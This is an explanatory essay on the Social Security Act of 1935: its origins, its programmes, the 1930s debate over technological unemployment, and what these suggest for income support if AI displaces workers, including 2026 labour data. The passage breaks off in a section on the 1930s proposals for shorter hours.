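# The Social Security Act of 1935 as a precedent for income support when machines displace workers

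## What the Social Security Act of 1935 set up, and the emergency behind it

US President Franklin D. Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act on 14 August 1935, in the sixth year of the Great Depression. The Act created a federal pension for retired workers, a joint federal and state system of unemployment insurance, and federal grants towards state payments to poor old people and poor children. Americans now mostly use "Social Security" to mean the pension alone, but the 1935 law covered several programmes, which did not all rest on the same idea of who should get support.

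In the Social Security Act of 1935, Congress decided what form income support would take, how much it would pay and for how long, who would get it, and who would pay for it. Anyone designing income support for people who lose their work to machines, including artificial intelligence, has to make the same decisions. The Act is therefore an obvious precedent to examine, though not necessarily a good one.

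Technological unemployment is the loss of work that occurs when machines or new methods reduce the need for labour faster than other jobs absorb the displaced workers. Ross (1937), in *Why Social Security?*, an official booklet for the public, gave the example of soft coal, where two miners in 1930 could produce as much as three had in 1900. The third miner is technologically unemployed only if he does not soon find a job elsewhere. Ross doubted that he would find one, because jobs in the growing trades often required skills that men from the older industries did not have. In a slump, a mine lays men off because customers stop buying, even if its equipment has not changed. Historians and economists still disagree about how much of the unemployment of the 1930s was caused by machines. Under the new unemployment insurance, an insured worker who had lost a job through no fault of his own could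 draw benefit whether the cause was a machine or the slump.

### The emergency in January 1935

Most of the figures for the emergency come from the Committee on Economic Security, the cabinet committee that designed the programme. In January 1935 it counted 18 million people, including children and the old, who depended on emergency relief, and about 10 million workers who had no employment other than relief work. Emergency relief was stopgap aid from federal, state and local governments, partly cash or goods and partly temporary public jobs. It cost about $1.8 billion a year, and more than 40 percent of the people on it were children under 16. Ross put unemployment among industrial workers at about 39 percent in 1932 and 1933. Those who kept their jobs also earned less. Average annual earnings fell from $1,475 in 1929 to $1,199 in 1932, although prices were falling too.

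The Committee did not think recovery would remove the problem. It estimated that unemployment among industrial workers had averaged 8 percent even in 1922–29, and that in the best of those years a little under 1.5 million people were out of work. Most households also had little to fall back on. In 1929, at the top of the boom, 44 percent of people working outside farming earned less than $1,000. Because of these numbers, the Committee proposed permanent institutions and not just a larger relief budget. It admitted that the country had only very limited statistics of unemployment, so the unemployment figures are less certain than they look.

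The figures on old age are even less certain. The Committee on Economic Security called it a conservative estimate that at least half of the roughly 7.5 million people over 65 were dependent on others. The Committee relied on a few state surveys, such as those in New York (1929) and Connecticut (1932), where nearly half of the people over 65 had incomes below $25 a month. Elsewhere in the same report, it wrote that at least one-third of Americans were dependent when they reached old age. Both statements can be true, because people who can support themselves at 65 may be unable to at 75, but the Committee did not reconcile them. DeWitt (2010), in *The Development of Social Security in America*, used 50 percent as the 1935 starting point for a chart of poverty among the elderly, while noting that no national statistics on the subject existed. The 50 percent figure is best read as a rough guess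 about dependency, which is not quite the same as poverty.

### What people relied on before

Older people relied mainly on their families. Several state surveys found that children, relatives and friends supported 30 to 50 percent of people over 65. Ross explained why this arrangement was weakening well before 1929. On a farm, an ageing parent could still earn room and board by doing useful work, but in a city that room and board cost the family money. Until 1870 more than half of the nation's workers worked on farms, and by 1930 only one in five did. Then the sons and daughters who had been paying for their parents lost their jobs and savings in the Depression.

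People without family could turn to the almshouse, or public poorhouse, and to local relief under old poor laws that nearly every state still had. The Committee on Economic Security could only estimate how many people lived in almshouses, because the last survey was more than ten years old.

By January 1935, 28 states and two territories had laws that provided pensions for needy old people, but only about 180,000 people were drawing one, at an average of $19.74 a month. Four times as many people over 65 were on the emergency relief lists. About a third of the laws let each county decide whether to take part, and the Committee described many of them as entirely nonfunctioning. According to DeWitt, about 3 percent of the elderly received a state pension, and fewer than 10 percent of workers had a private pension plan through their job. Forty-five states also had "mothers' pensions" for children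 who had lost a father's support, but fewer than half of the local authorities with power to pay them did so. The federal government had run one very large pension scheme, for Union veterans of the Civil War and their families. It accounted for 41.5 percent of the federal budget in 1893, but the people it covered were dying out.

Only one state, Wisconsin, had a law to support unemployed workers. The economist John R. Commons had devised the original bill, which came before every session of the legislature from 1921 until a version passed in 1932. Each Wisconsin employer built up a reserve for its own laid-off workers, who had no claim on other employers' reserves. Other states considered similar laws but held back because, according to the Social Welfare History Project's *Early History of Unemployment Insurance*, they feared putting their employers at a disadvantage against competitors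 in states without such a law. The Social Security Administration's *Chronology* records that the first unemployment cheque under any state law, for $15, went to a man in Madison, Wisconsin, in August 1936. This is hard to reconcile with DeWitt's remark that the Wisconsin scheme never went into effect.

Europe was decades ahead of the United States in social insurance. Germany had health insurance for workers from 1883 and a national retirement system from 1889, and Britain legislated for both health and unemployment insurance in 1911. By 1935, DeWitt notes, more than 20 countries had some form of social insurance. American planners borrowed the central idea, a compulsory fund that pays people when they can no longer earn, but not the European practice of adding government money to the contributions of workers and employers. They also took a warning from Britain, where mixing insurance with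 relief between 1924 and 1931 had somewhat discredited the unemployment scheme.

### The Committee on Economic Security

Roosevelt set up the Committee on Economic Security by executive order on 29 June 1934. The order, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *Committee on Economic Security (CES)*, gave it until 1 December to recommend measures for "the economic security of individuals". Frances Perkins, the Secretary of Labor, chaired it. The other four members were Henry Morgenthau Jr. of the Treasury, Attorney General Homer Cummings, Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace, and Harry Hopkins, who ran federal emergency relief. Professor Edwin Witte directed the staff, and a technical board of government officials oversaw the studies. An advisory council from outside government included the presidents of General Electric and Standard Oil of New Jersey, according to the membership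 list in the committee's *CES Report*.

The Committee first met on 13 August 1934 and released its report on 15 January 1935, about six weeks late. Two days later its allies introduced the bill in Congress. The whole process was very fast for a plan of this size. The members wrote that a piecemeal approach was necessary for practical reasons, and that waiting for a complete programme would probably mean acting too late.

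The Committee on Economic Security put "employment assurance" ahead of cash benefits, meaning that government should provide public work for able-bodied people whom private industry did not employ. Unemployment insurance would support workers for the first weeks, and those who had not found a private job by then would get a public one. The public jobs went into a separate law, the Emergency Relief Appropriation Act of April 1935, so the Social Security Act covers the plan's cash benefits but not its work program.

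### Three kinds of payment

Social insurance is compulsory public insurance that pays benefits as a right, without a means test, to people with a record of contributions or covered work. The Act's federal old-age pension is an example. Unlike a private insurer, the government can deliberately give low earners a better return on their contributions than high earners.

The Act's grants to the states paid for Old-Age Assistance, which was means-tested support for old people. Means-tested support goes only to people who show that their income and property are low.

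A universal payment is regular cash for everyone, or for everyone in an age group, regardless of work record or need. Congress enacted nothing like it in 1935, although a popular movement was demanding one. The movement's Townsend Plan would have paid a retirement benefit of $200 a month to every American aged 60 or over, when the average working American had an income of about $100 a month.

The distinction determines who gets money. Under social insurance on the 1935 model, a retired machinist with a long work record and a paid-off house gets a pension. A retired farmhand with neither does not, because farm work did not count towards the pension. The farmhand would get means-tested assistance, but the machinist may well not qualify. A universal payment costs more because it gives both the same amount.

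### The main parts of the Act

The statute, in the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Act of 1935* (1935), has eleven titles. Its four largest cash programmes worked as follows.

| Programme | Who ran it | Who paid | Who qualified | When money first went out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-age insurance | The federal Social Security Board | Workers and employers, through a payroll tax of 1 percent each from 1937, due to reach 3 percent each in 1949 | People aged 65 or over with at least $2,000 of covered wages, earned in at least five different years after 1936, who had left regular employment | Single lump sums from March 1937; monthly pensions from January 1940 |
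| Old-Age Assistance | The states, under plans that the Board approved | Half federal and half state or local money, on payments up to $30 a month | Needy people aged 65 or over (states could set the age at 70 until 1940) | February 1936 |
| Unemployment insurance | The states, under laws that the Board approved | Employers of eight or more, through a payroll tax of 1 percent in 1936, 2 percent in 1937 and 3 percent from 1938 | Workers who lost covered jobs and met their state's rules | August 1936 in Wisconsin; 22 states from January 1938; all states by July 1939 |
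| Aid to dependent children | The states, under plans that the Board approved | One-third federal, two-thirds state or local money, up to a monthly limit per child | Needy children under 16 who had lost a parent's support through death, absence or incapacity and lived with a relative | February 1936 |

Smaller titles gave grants for blind people, for the health and welfare of mothers and children, and for public health work.

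The payroll tax for old-age insurance was a percentage of the first $3,000 a year that a worker earned from an employer. The pension depended on the worker's total covered wages from 1937 to age 65. The monthly amount was one-half of 1 percent of the first $3,000, plus one-twelfth of 1 percent of the next $42,000, plus one-twenty-fourth of 1 percent of anything above $45,000, with a ceiling of $85. Someone who earned $100 a month for five years would have a total of $6,000 and a pension of $15 + $2.50, or $17.50 a month. After thirty years at the same wage, the total would be $36,000 and the pension $15 + $27.50, or $42.50, which is less than two and a half times the pension for six times the wages. The formula therefore favored low earners and people already in late middle age in 1937, who had few years left to earn covered wages. Congress rewrote it in 1939, before anyone had drawn a monthly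 pension under it.

Old-Age Assistance had no such formula. The Committee had wanted every state to pay enough, together with a person's other income, for a reasonable subsistence "compatible with decency and health". The final Act, as published by the Social Security Administration, required states only to help needy old people as far as practicable under their own conditions. A state could therefore pay very little and still have the federal government cover half.

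For unemployment insurance, Congress used a tax credit to overcome the fear of competition between states. An employer with a payroll of $100,000 in 1938 owed a federal tax of $3,000. If the state had an approved unemployment law, the employer could subtract what it paid into the state fund, up to 90 percent of the tax, leaving as little as $300 for the federal government. A state could not save its employers money by going without a law, because the whole $3,000 would then go to the federal Treasury, and its workers would get no unemployment benefit in return. According to the Social Security Administration, every state had an approved law by the end of June 1937.

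The dates in the table show that the Act's insurance programs started too late to serve as emergency relief. Means-tested payments with federal money reached people six months after Roosevelt signed the Act. Unemployment insurance took until 1938 in most of the states that started first, because the Act required two years of contributions before a state could pay benefits. Monthly pensions took more than four years. The Committee on Economic Security had said openly that unemployment insurance would not directly help people already out of work until industry rehired them. For the 10 million workers without ordinary jobs in January 1935, the immediate help was relief and public works, while the insurance was meant for future job losses.

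### What was left out

Health insurance was the largest omission. The Committee on Economic Security estimated that illness caused between a third and a half of all dependency in normal times, and that it cost families with incomes under $2,500 about $2.4 billion a year in lost wages and medical bills. But the Committee offered only general principles for a health scheme and promised a further report after consulting the medical profession. Without waiting for that report, the American Medical Association's House of Delegates met in emergency session on 4 February 1935 and opposed compulsory health insurance. The Committee filed its health report that June but, according to the Social Security Administration, did not publish it. Senator Robert Wagner introduced a national health insurance bill in 1939, but it died in committee.

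Congress also dropped the voluntary annuities that the Committee on Economic Security had proposed for the self-employed and others outside the compulsory pension. Wives, widows and children of insured workers had no monthly benefits of their own until the 1939 amendments, and workers who became disabled had no cash benefit under Social Security until 1956. The pension excluded whole occupations, including farm and domestic work, and DeWitt estimates that it covered only slightly more than half of workers in the economy.

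## Finding the cause: did machines create the unemployment of the 1930s?

The Social Security Act is a precedent for automation only if machines contributed to the unemployment of the 1930s, or if its programmes would have suited displaced workers anyway. Three independent claims are easy to confuse: that machines caused the mass unemployment of the Depression, that the belief that they had done so helped to pass the Act, and that the Act's programmes suit people whose jobs machines take over. Most of the evidence goes against machines as the cause. The belief probably influenced politics, though it is hard to say how much, and the programmes suit some displaced workers much better than others.

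### What people believed

Unions were complaining about machines well before the slump. Ciafone (2025), in *The Industrial Scrap Heap*, quotes delegates to the state labour federations of Ohio and Illinois who protested in 1921 that industry threw its old workers on the scrap heap. In 1925 the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, argued in a pamphlet that there was no limit to future unemployment and called for a six-hour day. In 1928 William Green, president of the American Federation of Labor, ranked displacement by machines among labour's most important problems. National unemployment was low in these years, but Ciafone cites economic historians who think there was a good deal of hidden distress, because factories were shedding workers and the new service industries were slow to take them on.

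Printing helps explain why the complaint persisted. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that typesetting machines displaced three or four of every five workers who had set and distributed type. Newspapers and magazines were multiplying, so most of these men found other work in the trade. Older printers did worse. Employers moved them to less skilled jobs, or they left on a union pension if they had one.

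In 1929 President Herbert Hoover's Committee on Recent Economic Changes wrote that electric power, new machinery and scientific management were displacing workers. It summed up the decade in the word "acceleration", and asked for continuing attention to "technological" unemployment as a newer problem, alongside the unemployment that came with slumps.

In 1930, in hearings printed as *Unemployment in the United States*, Congress heard the argument that a man who lost his place in a steel mill to new machinery could not start work as a barber the next day. Labour's programme, also described in the hearings, included shorter hours, higher wages, federal employment agencies and vocational guidance for workers whose crafts were disappearing.

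The British economist John Maynard Keynes took up the phrase in the same year, in his essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He called technological unemployment a "temporary phase of maladjustment" and thought that by 2030 people might work only about 15 hours a week. The Technocrats, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy, did not think the problem was temporary. They drew charts from a survey of more than 300 industries, in which employment peaked in 1918 while production kept rising until 1929. They argued from these charts that displaced workers could no longer buy what the machines produced, and that this had caused the Depression.

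Researchers had to find out how many of the workers who lost jobs in one group of industries found jobs in another, and they had poor data for it. The charts looked convincing but showed only that employment had fallen in the first group.

### Counting the displaced workers

Isador Lubin of the Institute of Economics studied 754 individuals laid off from manufacturing plants. According to testimony in the 1930 hearings, only 15 percent found work in the newer industries that were supposed to absorb them. That figure excludes people who returned to older trades, so the share who found any work could have been higher. It does suggest that the growth of garages and hotels did little to help laid-off factory workers directly.

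David Weintraub, then at the National Bureau of Economic Research, studied displacement using totals for the whole of manufacturing. *Estimates of Unemployment in the United States*, a Committee on Economic Security staff chapter, reports his finding that better methods displaced 2,832,000 manufacturing workers between 1920 and 1929, while higher output brought 2,416,000, or about 85 percent, back into manufacturing. That left 416,000 fewer people in manufacturing at the end of the decade. The totals don't show who filled the regained jobs, so some may have gone to school-leavers while the displaced men stayed out of work. Weintraub later directed the Works Progress Administration's National Research Project, a large federal study of changes in industrial techniques and their effect on the chances of re-employment.

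In 1934, the Marxist writer Lewis Corey gave a much darker account of the 1920s. Adding coal mining and the railroads to manufacturing, he counted 1,003,000 workers as permanently displaced. Part of the difference comes from how he defined displacement. Higher productivity had displaced 95,000 coal miners, but the industry had lost 171,000 in total because it was also selling less coal. Corey treated the lost sales as technological too, since trucks were taking traffic from the railroads and power plants were burning less coal. This is a reasonable way to count, but it should then also include the jobs that trucking created for drivers.

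The Committee's staff did so, using estimates of the number of employees attached to each industry:

| Industry | 1920 | 1927 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 11,183,000 | 10,598,000 | −585,000 |
| Steam railroads | 2,163,000 | 1,856,000 | −307,000 |
| Agriculture | 2,490,000 | 2,308,000 | −182,000 |
| Bus and truck transport | 750,000 | 1,900,000 | +1,150,000 |
| Construction | 932,000 | 1,563,000 | +631,000 |
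| Shops and wholesale trade | 3,215,000 | 4,623,000 | +1,408,000 |
| All industries | 29,948,000 | 35,573,000 | +5,625,000 |

The staff found "no clear evidence" that machines were raising unemployment overall. They added that displaced workers often waited a long time for another job, and that these delays caused much unemployment.

A longer series supports the same conclusion. The economist Paul Douglas estimated unemployment in manufacturing, transport, building and mining at 6.9 percent in 1907, 7.2 percent in 1910 and 7.5 percent in 1926. Unemployment in these good years rose slightly at most, but it should have risen much more if machines had been steadily adding to a pool of unemployable workers over two decades of rapid mechanisation. The large increases came in slumps, when the rate reached 16.4 percent in 1908 and 23.1 percent in 1921.

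### Why the jobs disappeared after 1929

Unemployment rose so quickly in the early 1930s that machines are unlikely to have been the main cause. Average unemployment went from 1.8 million in 1929 to 4.9 million in 1930, 8.6 million in 1931 and 12.8 million in 1932, according to estimates by Robert Nathan that the Committee's staff used. Employers do not install machines that quickly, especially when they cannot sell what they already make.

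The pattern of job losses across industries also looks like a collapse in demand. Between 1929 and 1933, employment fell by 48.4 percent in factories making durable goods and by 19.4 percent in those making nondurable goods. A family can put off buying a stove, and a firm can put off buying a lathe, but people have to keep buying food. Many employers also cut hours without replacing anyone. In Buffalo, New York, the share of employed workers on part time rose from 7 percent in 1929 to 33 percent in 1932.

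The economic historian Alexander Field has argued for more than twenty years that the 1930s were a period of remarkable technical progress. *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field, 2003) compares 1929 with 1941, the last year before full mobilisation for war, so that both ends fall near a peak in the business cycle. *The Great Depression’s Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) estimates that output per hour outside farming grew by almost 3 percent a year. Factories finished replacing overhead shafts and belts with small electric motors. Employment in research and development rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 27,777 in 1940. Governments built highways, airports and dams that made private business more productive.

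Field told the History News Network that the economy produced almost 40 percent more in 1941 than in 1929 with virtually no increase in hours. At 1941 productivity, employers could have matched 1929 output with about 71 percent of the 1929 hours (100 divided by 140). Production therefore had to rise by about 40 percent just to restore the amount of work there had been in 1929, and by more than that to employ a larger population.

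This is probably the best case for blaming machines. They did not throw 11 million people out of work between 1929 and 1932, but they did make it harder for an incomplete recovery to take everyone back. Unemployment was still 14.3 percent in 1937 and 9.9 percent in 1941, compared with 3.2 percent in 1929. (The economist Michael Darby, who counted people on work relief as employed, got 9.2 percent for 1937 and 6 percent for 1941.)

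Field himself describes the problem as a gap between what the economy could produce and what customers were buying, and does not blame the machines. Government spending closed that gap in the Second World War. The war is a slightly imperfect test of this explanation because two changes made it easier to employ everyone. The armed forces had 12.1 million people on active duty at their peak, about as many as had been unemployed in 1932, and Field finds that manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945. But mass unemployment did not return when the soldiers came home, although the techniques of the 1930s were still available.

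Most economists at the time drew a similar lesson. A history of the debate quoted in the blog post *Hans P. Neisser* (2014) describes a Keynesian consensus that nothing in the economy guaranteed new jobs for the technologically unemployed. Wartime full employment, and the hope that governments could repeat it in peacetime, then ended this pessimism.

Statistical studies have not settled how far new techniques reduced employment in the short run. *Did Technology Shocks Drive the Great Depression?* (Inklaar, de Jong and Gouma, 2011) found no statistical proof that changes in technology affected hours worked in manufacturing between 1919 and 1939. *Technology Shocks and the Great Depression* (Watanabe, 2016) found that before the Second World War, when technology improved, output changed little and firms used less labour and capital. *The Medium Is the Measure* (Alexopoulos and Cohen, 2016)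 found instead that new technology raised employment and lowered unemployment in 1909–49. These last two studies used quite different measures of technology. Watanabe inferred it from productivity data, corrected for factors such as idle capacity, while Alexopoulos and Cohen built indicators from the titles of works on technology. Neither result supports the idea that labour-saving machines set off the Depression.

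The clearest evidence of displacement comes from the concrete industry. *The labour market consequences of technology adoption* (Morin, 2016) compares concrete plants across the United States. Electricity prices fell fastest in states that relied on coal power, because coal plants were still improving while hydroelectric plants were already efficient. Concrete is too heavy to ship far, so firms could not move to where power was cheap. This lets Morin separate the effect of cheaper electricity from most other changes at the time. Plants with cheaper power used more electrical equipment per worker and cut jobs, with no significant change in output. Cheaper electricity accounts for 15 percent of the fall in employment at these plants, and its effect was stronger in counties where the Depression was deeper.

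Machines put some people out of work in the 1930s, and the slump made the losses worse. But 15 percent is a minority even in an industry where the effect is clear, and Morin leaves open whether the result holds for the whole economy. Customers who paid less for concrete could spend the difference elsewhere, and a study of concrete plants would not count any jobs that spending created.

*Answering the Call of Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, examines the mechanical switching that eliminated most jobs for telephone operators, who were largely young women. Later groups of young women were no less likely to have work, because clerical and service jobs grew. But ten years on, the women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. Many of them lost a good part of their earnings, even though national employment figures would show almost no effect.

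### Whether older workers were on the scrap heap

The campaign for pensions rested on a narrower claim, that machines were pushing out older workers in particular. The popular version of this claim also went further than the evidence. Ciafone reports that in the 1930 census, 70 percent of men and 11 percent of women aged 65 to 69 described themselves as working. Many did farm or domestic work, which the old-age pension later excluded. But the census was taken in April 1930, before most of the Depression's job losses.

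Some older men stopped work for reasons other than dismissal. In *Myth of the Industrial Scrap Heap*, Carter and Sutch (1996) used census data to follow movements out of work between 1900 and 1910. About one-fifth of men who reached 55 retired before they died. Many seem to have planned for it by saving, going into business for themselves and later selling up to live on the proceeds. This weakens the idea that retirement before Social Security was mostly a form of dismissal, but it provides little evidence about the 1930s, when many people had lost the savings such a plan depends on.

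Work in old age also declined over a far longer period than any one wave of machinery lasted. Short reports in *Economic History of Retirement in the United States* that an estimated 78 percent of men aged 65 and over were in the labour force in 1880, and less than 20 percent in 1990. The historians Ciafone cites attribute most of the apparent fall in the nineteenth century to the shrinking of agriculture.

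In *The Economic Problems of Old Age*, the staff of the Committee on Economic Security took a middle position that holds up fairly well. They wrote that mechanisation had put a growing premium on youth and speed, but that phrases like "scrap heap at 45" suggested exaggeration. They found no proof that employers had a general policy of dismissing older workers. A man with long service was less likely than a younger one to lose his job, but if he did, he struggled to find another because many firms would not hire anyone his age. Ciafone cites a New York state commission which found that 89 percent of manufacturing firms discriminated against applicants past middle age.

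The 1930 census of unemployment supports this. Among men who were out of work and looking for a job, 36 percent of those aged 25 to 29 had been unemployed for 14 weeks or more, compared with 52 percent of those aged 60 to 64. By May 1934 the difference was larger. In a sample of people on relief who were seeking work, 8 percent of those under 25 had gone four years or more without an ordinary job, compared with 25 percent of those aged 55 to 64, though the youngest had had less time in which to be unemployed. Older workers tended to be out of work longer, but these figures do not show how much of that was due to machines rather than age limits or the slump.

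### Whether the belief helped to win pensions

Ciafone argues that the belief in technological unemployment moved votes even though, she concedes, it did not entirely match the experience of older workers. She thinks it was powerful because unions, social reformers, fraternal societies and some employers all used it. It also singled out people who could stop working without seeming idle, because industry had worn them out and their retirement would free jobs for the young. When the Depression came and economists could not agree on its cause, the campaigners already had an explanation and a remedy.

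Her evidence includes a 1928 debate at the Taylor Society, a body of managers and engineers devoted to industrial efficiency, over whether workers should get a shorter week or a shorter working life. One proposal was to treat a substantial part of the extra income from new technology as a credit that workers could draw on after middle age. She also cites the Fraternal Order of Eagles, a mutual-aid society that campaigned for pensions, arguing that fast machinery had made old workers the victims of an economic system. In Milwaukee its 4,000 members signed up 10,000 people to a pension league.

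I̶t is clear from all this that campaigners used the argument, but less clear how much difference it made.

The belief that machines caused unemployment was already common in the 1920s, but it produced only small and patchy state pensions then, and the national leaders of the American Federation of Labor opposed even those for years. Federal pensions came only after millions of people had lost their jobs and savings, and Ciafone agrees that the crisis made them politically possible. The same belief supported a rival remedy, the 30-hour week, which Roosevelt rejected. The fear of machines probably made pensions easier to defend, but it did not determine what form the help would take.

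There is also little of this fear in the plan that Roosevelt received. The Committee on Economic Security built its case on the loss of earnings, whether from unemployment, old age, illness or the death of a breadwinner. It mentioned a "change in technique" in passing, alongside depression, as a reason why a worker with many years in a job might deserve extra weeks of benefit. Its staff wrote more about mechanisation in their chapter on old age, but they also gave other reasons for pensions, such as the growing number of old people and the difficulty of saving out of low wages.

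### How well the design fits displaced workers

The Committee did not base its plan on a theory about machines, so the plan does not fail if the theory is wrong. Paying benefits whatever the cause of unemployment is an advantage, because Morin found that concrete plants lost more jobs to electricity where the slump was worse, and no official could have told a laid-off worker whether electricity or the slump was to blame.

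The 1935 programmes fit technological unemployment less well in how long they support people. The Committee intended unemployment benefit for a limited period in which the worker could expect a new job soon. That suits a man whose factory is waiting for orders, but it suits a 45-year-old typesetter badly, because his trade has shrunk, many firms will not hire someone of his age, and his pension is twenty years away. The Committee proposed public jobs for such workers, but Congress did not make them a permanent part of the system. The programmes therefore work reasonably well for short spells of technological unemployment and for displacement close to retirement, but leave a large gap for workers who need longer support in mid-career.

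### AI and jobs in late 2026

The American labour market of late 2026 looks more like it did in 1929 than in 1933. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). The low rate is reassuring about the present but does not reliably predict what comes next, since the rate was even lower in 1929, before the mass unemployment of the 1930s.

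Direct counts of jobs lost to AI are small so far. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. The layoff count depends on the reasons companies give. A firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or it may stop hiring because of AI and never appear in the count.

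The more worrying evidence concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it saw no discernible fall in total headcount. According to Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. An ordinary hiring slowdown could explain some of the gap, since it hits first-time job seekers hardest.

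In the 1930s, the Committee's staff found that older workers suffered more from employers' refusal to hire them than from dismissal. If AI is now having an effect, it also seems to be on hiring, but for people at the start of their careers. The next group affected could be different again. Liu et al. (2025) found that technology in the twentieth century consistently raised demand for better-paid and more educated occupations, and their model predicts that AI will do the opposite.

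None of this amounts to mass technological unemployment, though that remains possible. Aaron Benanav, a critic of automation theories whom Ciafone quotes, counts waves of such predictions in the 1930s, 1950s, 1980s and 2010s, but warns that past errors do not prove the next prediction wrong. AI is improving quickly, and only a quarter of US businesses use it, according to the Census Bureau survey figures in the Fortune article. Employment data from 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how AI would affect jobs if most firms adopted it.

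### What to do when the cause is uncertain

Economists still disagree about what caused the unemployment of the 1930s, so policymakers who wait for them to agree on the cause of job losses may wait a very long time. The simplest response is to pay people who have lost work, whatever the cause. A benefit reserved for people displaced by AI would require someone to decide why each layoff happened, and would give employers and workers reasons to describe the same layoff differently.

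The cause of unemployment matters more for what happens after the first few months. A government that mistakes a slump for permanent displacement may pay people to leave work for good just before employers need them again. By mid-1943, according to Field, American war producers were short of labour, only three years after unemployment of 14.6 percent. If a government makes the opposite mistake, people use up their benefits while waiting for jobs that are not coming back. It therefore seems sensible to begin with help that is easy to reverse, such as cash and help with job searches, and to commit to retraining or early pensions as evidence grows that an occupation is not recovering.

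Officials can gather that evidence without deciding whether machines caused the unemployment. They can track how long people in each occupation and age group stay unemployed, whether employers are hiring in that occupation again, and how much people who find work earn compared with before. The Committee, which lacked such figures in 1935, listed better statistics among the benefits of a national unemployment insurance system. A government today could set rules in advance to extend support when re-employment in an occupation stays low for, say, a year, whatever the cause.

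Such rules would still miss people who never got a first job. A 22-year-old whom no firm has hired has no record of covered work and no lost wage for unemployment insurance to replace. If AI mainly reduces hiring, then layoffs and benefit claims could stay low while more young people go without work. A designer would need to track new hires as well as claims, and to offer these young people support other than insurance.

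## Choosing the form of support: jobs, insurance, means-tested aid or payments to everyone

In the winter of 1934–35, nearly all unemployed Americans had no unemployment insurance, like young people today who have never had a job. Politicians and campaigners were arguing over at least seven ways to support them and the elderly poor. Two of the seven relied on work and five on money.

The costs can be compared with Americans' total income, which was $46 billion in 1933, and all federal, state and local taxes, which were $8.2 billion in 1932, according to *Why The Townsend Old Age Revolving Pension Plan Is Impossible* (1935) by Edwin Witte, who directed the Committee on Economic Security's staff. The Committee's Technical Board estimated the cost of the official programme in a preliminary report, printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Security Act* hearings.

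| Option | What people would get | Rough cost a year | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment assurance | A public job when private industry offered none | No fixed sum; it depended on how many people government hired | The Committee, Harry Hopkins |
| Contributory insurance | A pension or weekly benefit based on past work | 4 to 5 percent of covered payrolls for unemployment and 4 percent for old age, plus $500 million from the Treasury | The Committee, several large employers |
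| Means-tested pensions | A small monthly payment to the needy old | $100 million from the Treasury | The Committee, states with pension laws |
| 30-hour week | A share of the existing work | Almost nothing to the Treasury | Hugo Black, the American Federation of Labor |
| Lundeen bill | Average wages for as long as unemployment lasted | About $12 billion for 10 million people at 1932 earnings | The Communist Party, many local unions |
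| Share Our Wealth | A homestead and a minimum income for every family | At least $60 billion in guaranteed incomes | Huey Long |
| Townsend Plan | $200 a month from the age of 60 | About $24 billion | Townsend clubs |

### Why the Committee put work before cash

The Committee on Economic Security reasoned that most people must live by work, so a programme of economic security had to aim first at maximum employment. It preferred private jobs and wanted government to hire more people when private firms hired fewer. It considered public work better than relief because workers kept their skills, the public got a road or a school for its money, and the wages created further jobs in private industry.

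The Committee also wanted to protect the insurance scheme. It thought insurance would start to turn into relief if the Treasury paid for further unemployment benefits after people had used up their entitlement. It therefore wanted public money to fund jobs and contributions to fund benefits.

The Committee considered work the most important form of support, but an insured worker would receive cash benefits first, because taking a public job straight away would remove him from consideration for his old one. The Committee called the later public job a "work benefit" because it replaced further cash payments. People outside the insurance scheme would become eligible for public work soon after losing a regular job, though officials would select them more carefully. Supervisors could dismiss anyone who did not work.

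The Committee thought that government might need to provide some of these jobs even in prosperous years, in places where an industry was declining or had too many workers. This part of the plan comes closest to a remedy for technological unemployment, but it was only a partial one, since the Committee said that public employment was not the final answer for such places.

Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, recounts in *On AI* (2026) that Roosevelt's aides told him jobs would cost more than cheques, because a work programme also has to pay for supervision and, in some cases, for housing and food. Roosevelt chose jobs anyway, to preserve people's self-respect as well as keep them from destitution. The Technical Board estimated that a comprehensive programme would cost $3 billion to $4 billion a year, and more if public employment was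 extensive.

Six members of the Committee's advisory council, including Gerard Swope of General Electric, wanted private employers to provide more of the guarantees of work and wages. They pointed to Wisconsin, where 70 companies had promised 3,000 workers two-thirds of full-time work and wages for at least 42 weeks, or about 54 percent of a normal year's pay. Such a promise is useful from a firm with steady sales, but a firm that has lost half its customers probably cannot keep it. The Wisconsin guarantees also covered only 3,000 workers, while 10 million were without ordinary jobs.

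The Committee saw contributory insurance and means-tested pensions as complements. People who were already old and poor could not build up a contribution record, so only a pension without contributions would help them. Younger workers could earn a better pension through contributions than means-tested aid was likely to pay. Five of the advisers also wanted workers to contribute to unemployment insurance, partly so that workers would see the plan as their own and not as a gratuity. Means-tested aid was by far the cheapest cash option, but mainly because few people would qualify and those who did would get little.

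### Shorter hours, full wages and shared wealth

Senator Hugo Black of Alabama proposed sharing out the remaining work. His December 1932 bill would have barred from interstate commerce any goods made by people who worked more than five days a week or six hours a day. The Senate passed it in April 1933, but Roosevelt's administration opposed it and it never became law. Radicals had demanded the same six-hour day in 1925.

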